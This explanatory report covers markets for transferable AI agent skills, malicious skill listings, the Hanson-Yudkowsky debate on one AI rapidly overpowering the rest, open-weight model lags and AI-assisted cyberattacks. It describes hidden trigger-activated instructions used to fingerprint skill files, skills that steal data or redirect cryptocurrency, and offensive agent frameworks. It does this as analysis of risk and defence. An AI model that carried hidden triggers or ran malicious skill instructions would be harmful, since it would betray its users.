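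Huang and colleagues propose giving each buyer a slightly different copy so that leaks can be traced. Instructions hidden in the file make an agent produce a coded reply to a special query, and the choice of words in the reply identifies the buyer. In tests, the method confirmed the owner 99.2% of the time and named the right buyer 99.3% of the time. It still confirmed the owner at least 86.4% of the time when the thief knew the method or when up to three buyers combined their copies. On open models, however, the hidden instructions lowered the average usefulness score by 9.8 points out of 100. They might also set off a buyer's security software, since instructions that stay inactive until someone sends a secret signal are reasonable grounds for suspicion. The method identifies the culprit only after the skill has leaked, and the seller may still have to sue.

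### Registries and stores

Most public skills are in registries, searchable catalogues from which an agent can install a skill with one command. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of three registries on 9 March 2026. The later figures are undated and come from Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory* (the front page of skills.sh) and a product description of ClawHub on hunted.space.

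| Registry | Skills on 9 March 2026 | Later figure | Where the files are |
|---|---|---|---|
| skills.sh | 86,800 | 1,522,971 | In the authors' own repositories |
| SkillsDirectory | 36,109 | None found | In the authors' own repositories |
| ClawHub | 18,412 | More than 52,700, including plugins | On ClawHub |

These figures overstate the choice available to a buyer. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Skill Market*, searched ClawHub, SkillHub, SkillNet and SkillsMP in June for skills related to software engineering. The searches returned 775,790 results, but many were the same skill appearing under several keywords, and removing duplicates left only 25,139 skills. Registries also rank skills one at a time, by relevance or popularity, and *Skill-Composer* (2026) notes that the top results often do the same thing while leaving part of the buyer's job uncovered.

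The front page of skills.sh shows install counts but no prices. The most popular skill, which helps agents find other skills, had 3.5 million installs. Many other skills come from companies that want agents to use their products. Microsoft's collection for its Azure cloud service had 7.7 million installs, and one for the office software Feishu had 16.6 million. Microsoft doesn't need to charge for an Azure skill if the skill leads customers to use more Azure.

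Chinese companies are trying a similar strategy. TMTPost's *腾讯、阿里、字节，混战Skill商店* (June 2026) reports that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance all opened skill stores in March. Only ByteDance's Coze let creators charge. Alibaba gave skills away and earned money from the computing that agents used to run them. Some of the clearest examples of people paying for skills were on the second-hand site Xianyu, where sellers repackaged open-source skills for customers who didn't know they could get them free.

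Selling on company component markets is more like selling ordinary business software. Salesforce launched AgentExchange in March 2025 with hundreds of agents from more than 200 partners. Huxiu's *别急着卖Skill* (2026), an opinion article, argues that sellers there offer access to a customer's existing workflow. For instance, a contract-signing skill from Docusign comes with the permissions, billing and commercial terms that a large buyer needs.

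### Asking prices and actual earnings

Paid skill files are cheap compared with most business software. AgentKit Works charges $19 for a set of prompts, $59 for a pack of 43 skills and $199 for a bundle of five larger kits. The company's *Where can I buy agent skills for Claude Code?* says that no marketplace dominates and advises buyers to look for a free sample first. AgentKit Works publishes one complete skill as a sample, which is a sensible response to Arrow's paradox but shows buyers nothing about the particular skill they want. Huang and colleagues report much higher prices, from $50 to over $5,000 a month, for subscriptions to agent capabilities.

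These are all asking prices, and there is much less evidence of what buyers pay. Wang and colleagues quote figures from Claw Mart, a store for skills and ready-made agent personas, which reported over 2,000 listings and over $100,000 in total earnings for creators by spring 2026, or roughly $50 per listing. Claw Mart's catalogue was about 2% of the size of skills.sh at the time, which suggests that the great majority of public skills were free, although no one seems to have measured the share directly.

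Mixergy's *How Nat Eliason’s OpenClaw earned $177,417* is about the entrepreneur behind Claw Mart, whose agent business made nearly $200,000 in about two months. That total includes services, software and other products, so it doesn't show how much skill files earn. By contrast, a developer wrote in *Will people buy and sell SKILL.md-style workflows?*, a post on Cursor's forum, that nobody had listed anything on a new skill marketplace after about a month.

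There is better data on hosted services, and the amounts of money are tiny. AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* tracked 214,572 services that agents can pay to call. On 5 December 2026, 97,660 of them had measured use, and their calls over the previous 30 days were worth $87,487 at list prices, or about 90 cents for each service used. AgentMarketIndex warns that the total isn't settled revenue. The index covers data feeds and other tools as well as skills, and it probably misses the private contracts through which large companies buy software.

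Earlier markets aren't very encouraging either. *SoK* (2026), a review of agent skills, treats OpenAI's GPT Store as an early way of distributing packaged skills, since each custom chatbot there combines instructions and tools for a particular job. When the store opened in January 2024, OpenAI promised to pay American creators based on how much people used their chatbots, but there are few figures on what they earned. Adapters for image generators have circulated widely since 2022 on sites such as Civitai, but users can download most of them for free.

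TMTPost suggests that skills are hard to price, even when people want them, because their results can vary and their running costs are unpredictable. An app does much the same thing for every customer, but a skill can produce different results with another model, or even on a second run with the same one. He Yu, an engineer who builds agents, gave two summarising skills the same document and instructions on one platform, and found a large difference in token use that nothing in the listings had indicated. A buyer may do better to pay £200 for a skill that halves the cost of each claim than £20 for one that doubles it.

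### Malicious and risky listings

A bad skill file can do more harm than an unhelpful document, because an agent follows its instructions and may run its scripts with the user's permissions. Criminals have used skills to steal private information and redirect cryptocurrency. Estimates of how common this is differ widely, mostly because they measure different things.

*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 listings from skillsmp and ClawHub. It separated evidence of harmful intent from exposure, meaning the damage a skill could do through the access it uses. An earlier study described in the paper collected 98,380 skills, ran the 4,287 suspicious-looking ones in a controlled environment and confirmed that 157 were malicious.

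| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| ClawHub skills that its scanners flag | 46.8% |
| skills.sh skills that its scanners flag | 23% |
| SkillsDirectory skills that its scanners flag | 6% |
| Listings with serious exposure, in Pandey and colleagues' sample | About 25% |
| Listings with signs of harmful intent, in the same sample | About 5% |
| Malicious skills that the earlier study confirmed, out of all it collected | 0.16% |

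The scanners' figures are almost certainly too high as estimates of how many skills are malicious. A scanner usually reads a skill by itself, so a file that asks for a password looks suspicious even if it belongs to a well-known password manager. Holzbauer and colleagues checked 2,887 flagged cases against the surrounding software projects, and only 15, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. This check could miss a project that is malicious as a whole. The confirmed rate of 0.16% is probably too low, because the study that produced it never ran the skills that looked harmless. Even so, 0.16% of the 1,522,971 skills on skills.sh would be about 2,400 malicious skills.

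Risky access is a more common problem than malice. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, half the listings could run system commands and 13% could reach login details. Authors can list the tools that a skill uses, but only 770 of 6,061 did so, and 59% of those lists were incomplete. The list doesn't limit the skill to those tools, and at least one major agent treats it as permission to use them without asking the user. Pandey and colleagues left out both the most popular skills and those that hardly anyone used, so their figures cover only skills of middling popularity.

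A skill can also become dangerous after a buyer has checked it. Registries that only link to other people's repositories may keep a link after the owner abandons the account, and a stranger may then be able to take over the address. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven repositories with this problem, which affected 121 skills, including one with more than 1,000 installs.

Registries mostly respond by scanning skills. ClawHub uses the malware service VirusTotal and a language model, skills.sh shows results from several outside scanners, and SkillsDirectory applies more than 50 automatic rules and moderates submissions. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) also recommends compulsory review before publication and checks on where each component came from. It advises companies to treat skills like other outside software by keeping an inventory, reviewing each skill before installation and watching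 for later changes. For the insurer's customers, such a review could easily cost more than the file, which gives a known seller with a reputation to lose an advantage over an anonymous seller with a better file.

### Whether the money is in the file

According to Huxiu's article, customers seldom pay for a skill file itself, and sellers can expect steadier income from hosting a service, fitting a skill to each customer's business, taking responsibility for results, or using free skills to sell another product.

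The insurer's costs support this view. A rival that buys the water-damage file still has to test it on its own claims and keep it up to date. The purchase saves only the writing, estimated earlier at $760 (eight hours at $95). If a program can write a similar file from public sources for almost nothing, the insurer can charge only for what the program couldn't find. That may be valuable, since the insurer spent £100,000 supervising the claims from which it learned those rules. But much of what it learned, such as which Leeds contractors to trust, is of little use to a company elsewhere.

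The evidence from markets is less clear. Companies do give away skills to sell cloud services, and subscriptions have higher asking prices than files. But Huxiu supports its argument with examples and doesn't compare revenues. The services in AgentMarketIndex are already hosted, yet their average income is negligible. Hosting lets sellers charge for a skill but doesn't create demand for it. Customers may also have good reasons to prefer a file, such as keeping claimants' medical details on their own computers.

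Regular updates probably give a seller the best protection against copying where the facts change quickly. GWU OSPO describes a skill from Syracuse University that prepares research budgets using current salary caps and overhead rates. An outdated copy still produces a neat spreadsheet, but it uses last year's rules. Cao and colleagues found that 2,067 of 13,564 software skills pointed to repositories that no longer existed, so buyers can't assume that a free skill's author will maintain it.

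The value of upkeep depends on how fast the content goes out of date. If a share *d* of a skill's rules changes each month, and every rule is equally likely to change, a copy that nobody updates still has

(1 − *d*)ᵗ

of its rules correct after *t* months. With 1% changing each month, 89% are still correct after a year, and a leaked copy is nearly as good as the original. With 10%, only 28% are still correct. The insurer's rule about surveyors might stay the same for years, so a customer would have little reason to pay for it twice. Local repair prices change all the time, and an insurer that collects them every month could charge a subscription even if every customer had a copy of last month's list.

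## What transferable skills do to the spread of AI capabilities

If a rival learns the insurer's rules on water damage, the insurer loses some customers. The spread of a skill matters much more when the skill is finding flaws in software or designing experiments. Such a skill may reach every AI developer within months, or the developer whose model learned it first may pull further ahead. Two writers argued about which to expect in 2008, when AI systems had little to trade.

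### The argument between Yudkowsky and Hanson

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts from late 2008 and the transcript of a live 2011 debate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thought there was more than a 10% chance that a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, a jump they called "foom". Robin Hanson, the economist who had imagined the copied contract lawyer, put the chance below 1%.

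Part of the disagreement was about trade. If AIs can exchange what they learn, each improvement spreads and they all grow together. If they can't, improvements build up inside one system. In a post called "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect the second outcome:

1. Human abilities depend on one another. A machine probably couldn't match people at biology research without a general mind behind it, just as no economy makes toasters and nothing else. A market of narrow specialists is therefore unlikely.
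2. AI designs differ too much. In 2008 nobody could buy learned content and plug it into a new system. A chess programmer could get a database of games, but that was only raw material.
3. Even AIs with identical code learn differently. If two of them see an apple, each forms its own concept of it, and whatever they build on those concepts is "effectively written in a different language".
4. The cheaper computing gets, the easier it is to share raw data and let each AI repeat the learning.
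5. Improvements to an AI's own code face the same barriers. AIs that could adapt one another's improvements would already understand AI theory, and by then one of them would probably have started its rapid growth.

Yudkowsky accepted that AIs with the same design and programmers might manage to trade "with a fair amount of work", and that superintelligent AIs might eventually overcome the problem.

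Hanson replied three days later in "Shared AI Wins". He wrote that most technologies start in many forms and then converge, as cars did after the steam-powered ones, because people find out what works and users benefit from choosing what others use. AI researchers, he thought, neglected compatibility because they wanted to publish papers, but companies that sold software would try harder to match standards. Hanson also thought an AI needed a huge amount of content, including facts and habits of attention. He called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right mathematical design would be enough. Because no group could build up so much content alone, he expected groups that shared to beat those that didn't.

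In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky compared AI projects to species, whose members share genes with each other but not with other species. Hanson answered that a programming language with many users improves faster because more people help to improve it. He added that chimpanzees couldn't copy what made humans successful, but that perhaps half of the spread of farming came from neighbours who copied the farmers, and that copying was easier still in the Industrial Revolution.

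### How the premises have held up

A 2023 review of the two men's predictions clearly favored Hanson on this point. By then, most leading systems used the same kind of neural network, the transformer. Developers routinely reused parts of one network in another, and hobbyists merged image generators by averaging their weights.

Several commenters objected that averaging works only for models that share a starting point and early training, and that companies still trained each new language model mostly from scratch. One thought that two unrelated language models could exchange knowledge only if one trained on the other's outputs. Another suggested that language models had little to exchange anyway, since they had all been trained on much the same text.

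The reviewer and the commenters were partly talking about different routes. The table separates the claims.

| Claim | How it looks in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: matching people at one job takes general ability | Largely right. Firms adapt general models to particular jobs |
| Yudkowsky: different designs prevent trade | Mostly right for weights, wrong for skill files and outputs |
| Yudkowsky: even identical designs learn in private languages | Mostly right if they start from different random weights, wrong for copies of one trained model |
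| Yudkowsky: repeating the learning will be easier than moving the result | Often right for weights |
| Hanson: designs will converge on standards | Right |
| Hanson: raw data and a good design won't be enough | Mostly wrong |
| Hanson: groups that share will beat those that don't | Not so far |

Convergence helped less with weights than Hanson's argument implies, because adapters need a common base model as well as a common design.

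Text works much better as a medium of trade because language models learn from human writing. Today's models already share English, whereas Yudkowsky expected two AIs to have to build a common language, starting from objects they could both see. People can read English too, which weakens his claim that the barrier to sharing AI improvements with humans is "essentially absolute". For example, a claims handler can learn the surveyor rule from the same page as the agent, but couldn't learn it from an adapter.

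Yudkowsky's fourth premise has held up well, but it undermines his conclusion. When Chen and colleagues moved people's film preferences to a new base model, the new model did best when it learned them again from examples. A rival that buys 10,000 of the insurer's decisions also relies on learning the skill again from examples. If examples are easy to get and training is cheap, an ability can spread widely even though nobody can move the weights that hold it.

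Hanson was right that AIs would have to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage". But he had hopes for Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand, whereas today's models got most of that heritage from ordinary text. Sharing has not won so far. The leading models still come from companies that keep their weights secret, and the groups that publish theirs are some way behind.

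### How far open-weight models trail

The lag between open-weight and closed models gives a rough idea of how fast general ability spreads. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a public closed model first reached each open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

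Other measures mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI averaged the lag over the first five months of 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks. It found a lag of four months if an open model only had to be statistically close to the older closed model, and six if it had to score higher. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks models can complete. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* give figures for hacking skills. An undated comparison, *How far behind are open models*, separated public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

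| What was measured | Source | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General index, 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 3 months |
| General index, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 to 6 months |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Hacking skills, mid-2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking skills, October 2026 | Barry | 6 to 7 months |
| Public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models* | 4 to 6 months |
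| Private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models* | 8 to 10 months |

The private benchmarks are a reason to treat three months as a low estimate. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models may tune them more heavily for public tests than closed developers do. Closed developers also withhold some of their strongest models, so they may have reached a given score well before any released model did.

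The lag behind closed models shows no clear trend. Epoch AI's average was three months from 2023 to late 2025 and rose to four months in early 2026, while AISI's figure for hacking, previously six to ten months, fell. Even a steady lag can mean a large difference in ability. Mozilla estimates that closed models double the length of task they can handle every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lead of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long.

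### What a skill adds to a cheaper model

These lags describe models in general use. Someone who wants a cheap model for one job can give it a skill file or an adapter, and the model may then do that job better than its general score suggests.

The EvoMoSkill experiments tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model that had its own skill files, against Claude Opus 4.6, which had none. Qwen beat Opus on household tasks and almost matched it on questions, but was far behind on spreadsheets. A skill file can make up for a large difference between models when the job consists of steps that someone can write down, but it makes up for much less when each case needs fresh judgement.

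Suppose a job takes 30 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 0.95³⁰, or 21%, of attempts. A stronger model with 98.5% accuracy per step succeeds in 64%. With a skill whose scripts handle 22 of the steps, the weaker model has only eight left and succeeds in 0.95⁸, or 66%, of attempts, slightly more than the stronger model without the skill. The stronger model reaches 89% with the same skill, but the weaker one may be good enough for a user who needs the job done only occasionally.

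Skills can also pass from the best models to cheaper ones, as they did when Zep's software compiled skill files from Claude Opus 5.5's successes. Someone using this method needs the leading model only long enough to produce the skill file, which will still work if the provider closes their account the next day. For a job packaged this way, the lag may be days instead of months. But most of Zep's gains came on tasks that Opus had already solved, so the general lag still matters for new problems.

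### Rules based on compute or on a model tested alone

Some laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models need special scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and California's law on frontier models covers those above 10²⁶.

Compute is already an imperfect guide to ability. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for the first version of GPT-4 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for the open-weight Kimi K2.5. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scores 126 and Kimi K2.5 scores 148. The EU's compute threshold therefore covers GPT-4 but not the much stronger Kimi K2.5, although regulators can also designate models below the threshold. Grok 4 scores 147 and may have taken 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, but Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for Grok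 4 speculative.

Transferable skills weaken the connection further. A common rule of thumb puts training operations at six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. If the insurer fine-tunes a model of 8 billion weights on 50,000 claims of 1,000 tokens each, that comes to

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁷) = 2.4 × 10¹⁸,

or about one four-millionth of the EU's threshold. An adapter needs no more than that, and a skill file needs no training at all. Even a law that adds fine-tuning to the original total would hardly notice the difference.

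Compute thresholds still identify the few companies that can afford to build the most capable base models, which matters because a skill can't do much without a capable base. But a regulator can't tell from these thresholds what a finished system will be able to do.

AISI says its safety tests probably underestimate open-weight models slightly because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. Tests before release also can't include skill files that people write afterwards. If a dangerous file appears later, the provider of a hosted model can test the model again, add safeguards or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, and AISI notes that users can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

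Testers could reduce the problem by giving each model the best tools and skill files available for the dangerous task, then leaving a safety margin for better ones. The size of that margin is hard to set because the benefit of a skill file varies so much between models and tasks.

Regulators could also ask registries to remove dangerous skills. This would make the skills harder to find by accident, but a determined person could still email them as a text file or an adapter. Restricting open-weight models would have a wider effect, but it would also hurt users such as an insurer that wants to keep medical details on its own machines. So far the White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk. It doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

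### Attackers with cheap models and automated tools

In late 2026, the clearest evidence that packaged skills were spreading to people who might misuse them came from cybercrime. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported a warning from David Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders. Software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

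Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that by 24 November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in these attacks since September. Attackers were combining "agentic offensive frameworks", software that security professionals designed for authorised practice attacks, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models. The agency stressed that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

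A framework of this kind is a harness with skills built in. Professionals put their methods into software once, and any capable model can now apply them. That would explain why the attacks were familiar, since packaging can spread existing expertise without adding to it.

Familiar attacks can still do a lot of harm. If one network in 200 has a certain unpatched flaw, a criminal who tries ten networks a week breaks into one about every 20 weeks. With agents that try 1,000 a week, the same criminal breaks into about five. Running the agents needn't cost much. AISI estimated that a long practice attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run, although V4-Pro didn't get as far into the simulated network.

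The NCSC's account doesn't show how much of the rise came from open-weight models, because it also mentions resold access to closed models. If resellers supplied most attackers, restricting open models would have prevented little of the rise.

A week later, on 1 December, the NCSC's tone had changed when it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two AI models had solved AISI's hardest practice network, which contained no deliberately planted flaw, and the NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". The two statements are compatible because in November the agency was describing what criminals had done with the models they could get, and in December it was describing what the best models could do in a test.

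If open-weight models reach that level after the usual lag, which AISI puts at four to seven months, such a model would become available for anyone to download between April and July 2027. AISI warned in mid-2026 that the past lag might not predict how soon open models would match the latest jumps in ability.

Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

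### What slows the spread

Downloading a model is free, but running it costs money. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, which take up 1.1 terabytes even at one byte each, so a user needs several high-end chips to load it. Most users can rent these chips. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, report that the hosting company Fireworks alone processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Cost therefore limits how many instances someone can run more than it limits who can run one. Hosting companies can also refuse suspicious customers, but that doesn't stop an attacker who owns the chips.

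The need for local knowledge slows the spread of some skills far more than others. The insurer's file loses much of its value at another company because that company has its own policies and contractors. But thousands of companies run the same email server software, so a method for breaking into one company's server may work on many others.

The need for a verifier also makes skills spread unevenly. An agent that tries to break into a computer soon learns whether it succeeded, so it can practise easily and keep the methods that work. Feedback on a refused insurance claim comes much more slowly. Skills in programming and hacking should therefore spread sooner than those that depend on slow or disputed judgements.

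A developer has the most control when it hosts the model, because it can keep the weights and skill files on its own servers, watch for misuse and close accounts. Resellers and distillation weaken that control, but they take money and effort, and an attacker who relies on a reseller can lose access at any time. These obstacles are weakest for hacking with an open-weight model, since the attacker gets quick feedback, has many similar targets and doesn't need a provider's permission.

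### Whether the company with the most experience pulls ahead

Transferable skills could also concentrate ability in a few companies. Instances that share a base model can learn from one another through their weights, as happens when Cursor retrains Composer on live use, while competitors can get only text and outputs. In this respect AI companies do resemble Yudkowsky's species, and the company with the largest number of similar instances has the most experience to pool.

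That company's advantage is greatest in rare cases. Suppose a certain programming fault turns up once in 100,000 tasks. A developer whose instances do 10 million tasks a month will see it about 100 times. One whose instances do 10,000 has only a

1 − 0.99999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 9.5%

chance of seeing it at all. Both see plenty of common faults. Better handling of rare ones may attract more customers, who bring more experience. Hanson's remark about programming languages supports this argument too, if one company owns the language and keeps the improvements. In 2008 he had listed "cumulative advantage", where past wins help a competitor win again, among the things that widen a leader's margin. Leaks and shared standards were among those that narrow it.

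But a developer can't pool everything its customers' instances learn. Many business contracts forbid training on customers' data, and retraining on live use mostly captures what customers have in common. The insurer owns the data on its 1,000 claims and can take its notes to another provider.

Cloutier and colleagues give evidence that AI capabilities are spreading more widely. In August 2026 they judged that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow quickly. Investors worried that models would become commodities. Mozilla found that an open model scored within two points of Claude Fable 5 on a general index at 30% of the price. Public skill files make models more interchangeable because a customer can use the files with whichever model is cheapest.

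Both effects can happen at once, since the leader's margin is roughly

margin = leader's pace × followers' lag.

By Raschka's figures, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, a margin of 31 points and a lag of 93 days. The leading score has therefore risen by about a third of a point a day. If pooled experience doubled that pace and the lag stayed the same, the margin would grow to 62 points. If shared skills halved the lag instead, the margin would shrink to about 15 points.

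If pooled experience already gave the leaders a decisive advantage, the lag would probably be growing, and so far it isn't. This is weak evidence, because retraining on live use is new and the companies that do most of it may not disclose it. Even if the lag stays at 93 days, competitors would catch up too late if one AI outgrew the rest of the world within weeks, as Yudkowsky feared. Hanson has been mostly right about whether AIs can share what they learn, but a short lag protects the followers only if the leader's pace stays moderate.

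## What transferable skills do to the economics of AI labour

An insurer that settles claims with 500 copies of one trained AI instance pays for the training once, instead of having to train 500 employees. That can save a lot of money, but who gets the savings depends on how many firms can use the skill, how easily others can imitate it and who owns the chips.

### Training once, running many

Without the cost of fitting each copy to its post, the earlier formula for the cost per AI worker is

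*F*/*n* + *c*,

where *F* is the cost of training, *c* a year's running costs and *n* the number of workers. People each need their own training, so their average cost stays about the same however many the firm employs. Suppose the insurer's £100,000 of training stays useful for a year, and each copy uses £6,000 of computing in that time. Suppose also that a human handler earns £36,000 and needs £10,000 of training, which comes to £2,500 a year for someone who stays four years.

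| Number of workers | Yearly cost per AI worker | Yearly cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £106,000 | £38,500 |
| 4 | £31,000 | £38,500 |
| 50 | £8,000 | £38,500 |
| 500 | £6,200 | £38,500 |

AI labour becomes cheaper than human labour once the work needs at least four workers. With 500 workers who each settle 12,000 claims a year, a claim costs 52p if an AI copy handles it and £3.21 if a person does. The saving depends on copying, because people would be cheaper at any scale if every instance needed its own £100,000 of training. Adapting each copy to its office might take another £3,000 of staff time, but a copy would still cost less than a quarter as much as a person.

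Competition can limit what the insurer charges other firms for using the skill. Once it has paid for the training, each additional claim costs only 50p of computing. If it charges £1, a competitor with an equally good skill and spare chips can take its customers by charging 90p. The two will probably undercut each other until the price is close to 50p, and then neither recovers the £100,000 from sales.

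An insurer that needs 500 handlers would still pay to train the instance, even if it never expected to sell a decision, because using the skill in its own work saves £32,500 a year on each handler, or £16.25 million before training costs. Too little investment is a greater danger for skills that thousands of small firms would each use occasionally, because none of them saves enough to pay for the training alone.

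The owner of a skill can charge more than *c* while customers have no cheaper alternative. If a customer has *m* claims a year and could acquire the skill independently for *R*, the most it should pay per claim is about

50p + *R*/*m*,

or £3.21 if that is lower, since it could hire a person instead. Take *R* as £10,000, the price in the earlier example of buying 10,000 decisions to imitate. An insurer with 5,000 claims a year would pay up to £2.50 each, while one with 500,000 would pay no more than 52p. The owner of a scarce skill therefore earns its margin mostly from small customers. The margin lasts longest when imitation is difficult, for instance because the skill depends on rare cases or on private data that changes every month.

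### Increasing returns

The formula treats *c* as fixed. But Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* that a larger AI workforce can also make each worker cheaper to run, because a developer that expects to run many copies can justify spending more on training.

Let *T* be the computing that a developer spends on training and *I* the computing it spends on inference, which means running the trained model. The argument has two assumptions. One is that running twice as many copies of the same model doubles the output. The other is that a developer can exchange one kind of computing for the other and get the same output:

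*f*(*T*, *I*) = *f*(*T*/*x*, *I* × *x*^γ).

For example, a developer can train a small model for longer than usual so that it costs less to run, or have a cheaper model attempt each problem many times and keep the best answer. Setting *x* equal to *T* gives *f*(1, *I* × *T*^γ). Since output is proportional to inference computing, it follows that

output ∝ *I* × *T*^γ.

Erdil and Besiroglu put γ at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Doubling the number of chips allows twice as much training and inference, so output rises by a factor of 2^(1+γ), or fourfold if γ is 1. Human economies also get increasing returns from research, but they can't copy a trained worker.

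The essay extends this to an imaginary economy in which AIs make computer chips and reinvest everything they earn. Each time the chips and the training both double, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^γ, so growth keeps accelerating. The essay calls many of its assumptions unrealistic, such as the one that chips never wear out.

It also states some limits of its own. Developers can usually trade training compute for inference compute over only a few orders of magnitude, and beyond some point more training doesn't improve performance on a given task. A model that already reads every invoice correctly won't read them better after further training. The basic calculation also ignores falling prices, which matter a lot to anyone who sells the output.

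A shortage of chips could remove much of the saving. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and if firms compete for too few chips, *c* rises. In the insurer's case, the cost of computing for one copy could rise from £6,000 to about £38,000 a year before people became cheaper, and most of the saving would then go to the chips' owners. But supply is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

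Limited demand is a stronger objection for many office jobs. The insurer gets 500,000 claims a month and has no use for the capacity to settle two million. Cheaper settlement might lead it to offer new kinds of cover, such as for small items whose claims are worth deciding at 52p each but not at £3.21. Still, quadrupling its capacity won't quadruple its revenue.

Some skills are useful to only one firm or office, and increasing returns do little for them because so few workers will ever use them. If the Leeds office needs three handlers with training specific to that office, AI costs £39,333 per worker, compared with £38,500 for people.

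### Four kinds of skill

Two properties of a skill largely determine who profits from it. They are the cost of packaging it, *P*, and the cost of fitting it to each firm that uses it, *a*. If *M* firms share the packaging, each pays

*P*/*M* + *a*.

The table uses assumed costs of £500 for cheap packaging, £50,000 for costly packaging, £100 for fitting when transfer is easy and £10,000 for fitting when it is hard.

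| Transfer | Packaging | Cost per firm with 2 firms | Cost per firm with 100 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Cheap | £350 | £105 |
| Easy | Costly | £25,100 | £600 |
| Hard | Cheap | £10,250 | £10,005 |
| Hard | Costly | £35,000 | £10,500 |

The cost of packaging a skill matters most when there are two firms, but with 100 firms transfer is nearly all that matters, because they can split the cost of packaging while each has to pay for its own fitting.

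The script that compares repair quotes is easy to package and transfer. Several firms could write one, so its price will be close to zero, and the gains will go to customers and to companies that sell computing. Few instances need to specialise in comparing quotes, because any capable instance can load the script for ten minutes and then do something else. A better version could reach every firm within days, delayed mainly by testing and approval.

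A file on subsidence might take engineers months to write and test, even though any good model could then follow it. Its author can earn a lot by hosting it, but almost nothing if it leaks. Such files will probably come from firms large enough for their own use to justify the cost, or from groups of firms that share it. The skill could take years to appear, though it could then spread within weeks. The world might have only one or two specialist suppliers, each using copies to serve thousands of firms.

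The list of contractors that the Leeds office trusts is easy to write down but of little use elsewhere. An adapter tied to one base model is also hard to use elsewhere, for technical reasons. The firm that learned the skill gets the savings but has little to sell. The developer of the base model may benefit too, because customers with many adapters are reluctant to switch. There will be many small specialists, at least one for each firm or base model. A new skill can reach all of a firm's similar instances within minutes, but other firms have to learn their own versions.

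The skill of judging whether a claimant's story is plausible may be hard to transfer and costly to package. If so, people who are good at it keep their bargaining power, as does the owner of any AI instance that has learned it. Specialists stay scarce, and the skill spreads between firms about as slowly as it does between people. But the owner of a skilled AI can copy the whole instance and have 500 of them the next day.

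Skills can move between these groups over time. A better base model may follow instructions that the last one couldn't, and better software may package in minutes a skill that once took engineers months to package. Both changes reduce what the owner of a skill can charge.

### Central decisions and local knowledge

If skills and local knowledge can be transferred, a firm has less reason to leave decisions to the people who first had those skills and that knowledge. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge is local, changes constantly and is hard to express. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that powerful AI weakens this objection to central planning in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER).

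Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who could each run a café in a chain. Contracts can't cover every situation, so the effort people make depends on what they would have if negotiations broke down. A manager who owns the café's ovens benefits personally from learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. If nobody else can acquire that knowledge, the chain does better when the manager also owns the ovens. If AI can record the knowledge, headquarters can own both the knowledge and the ovens.

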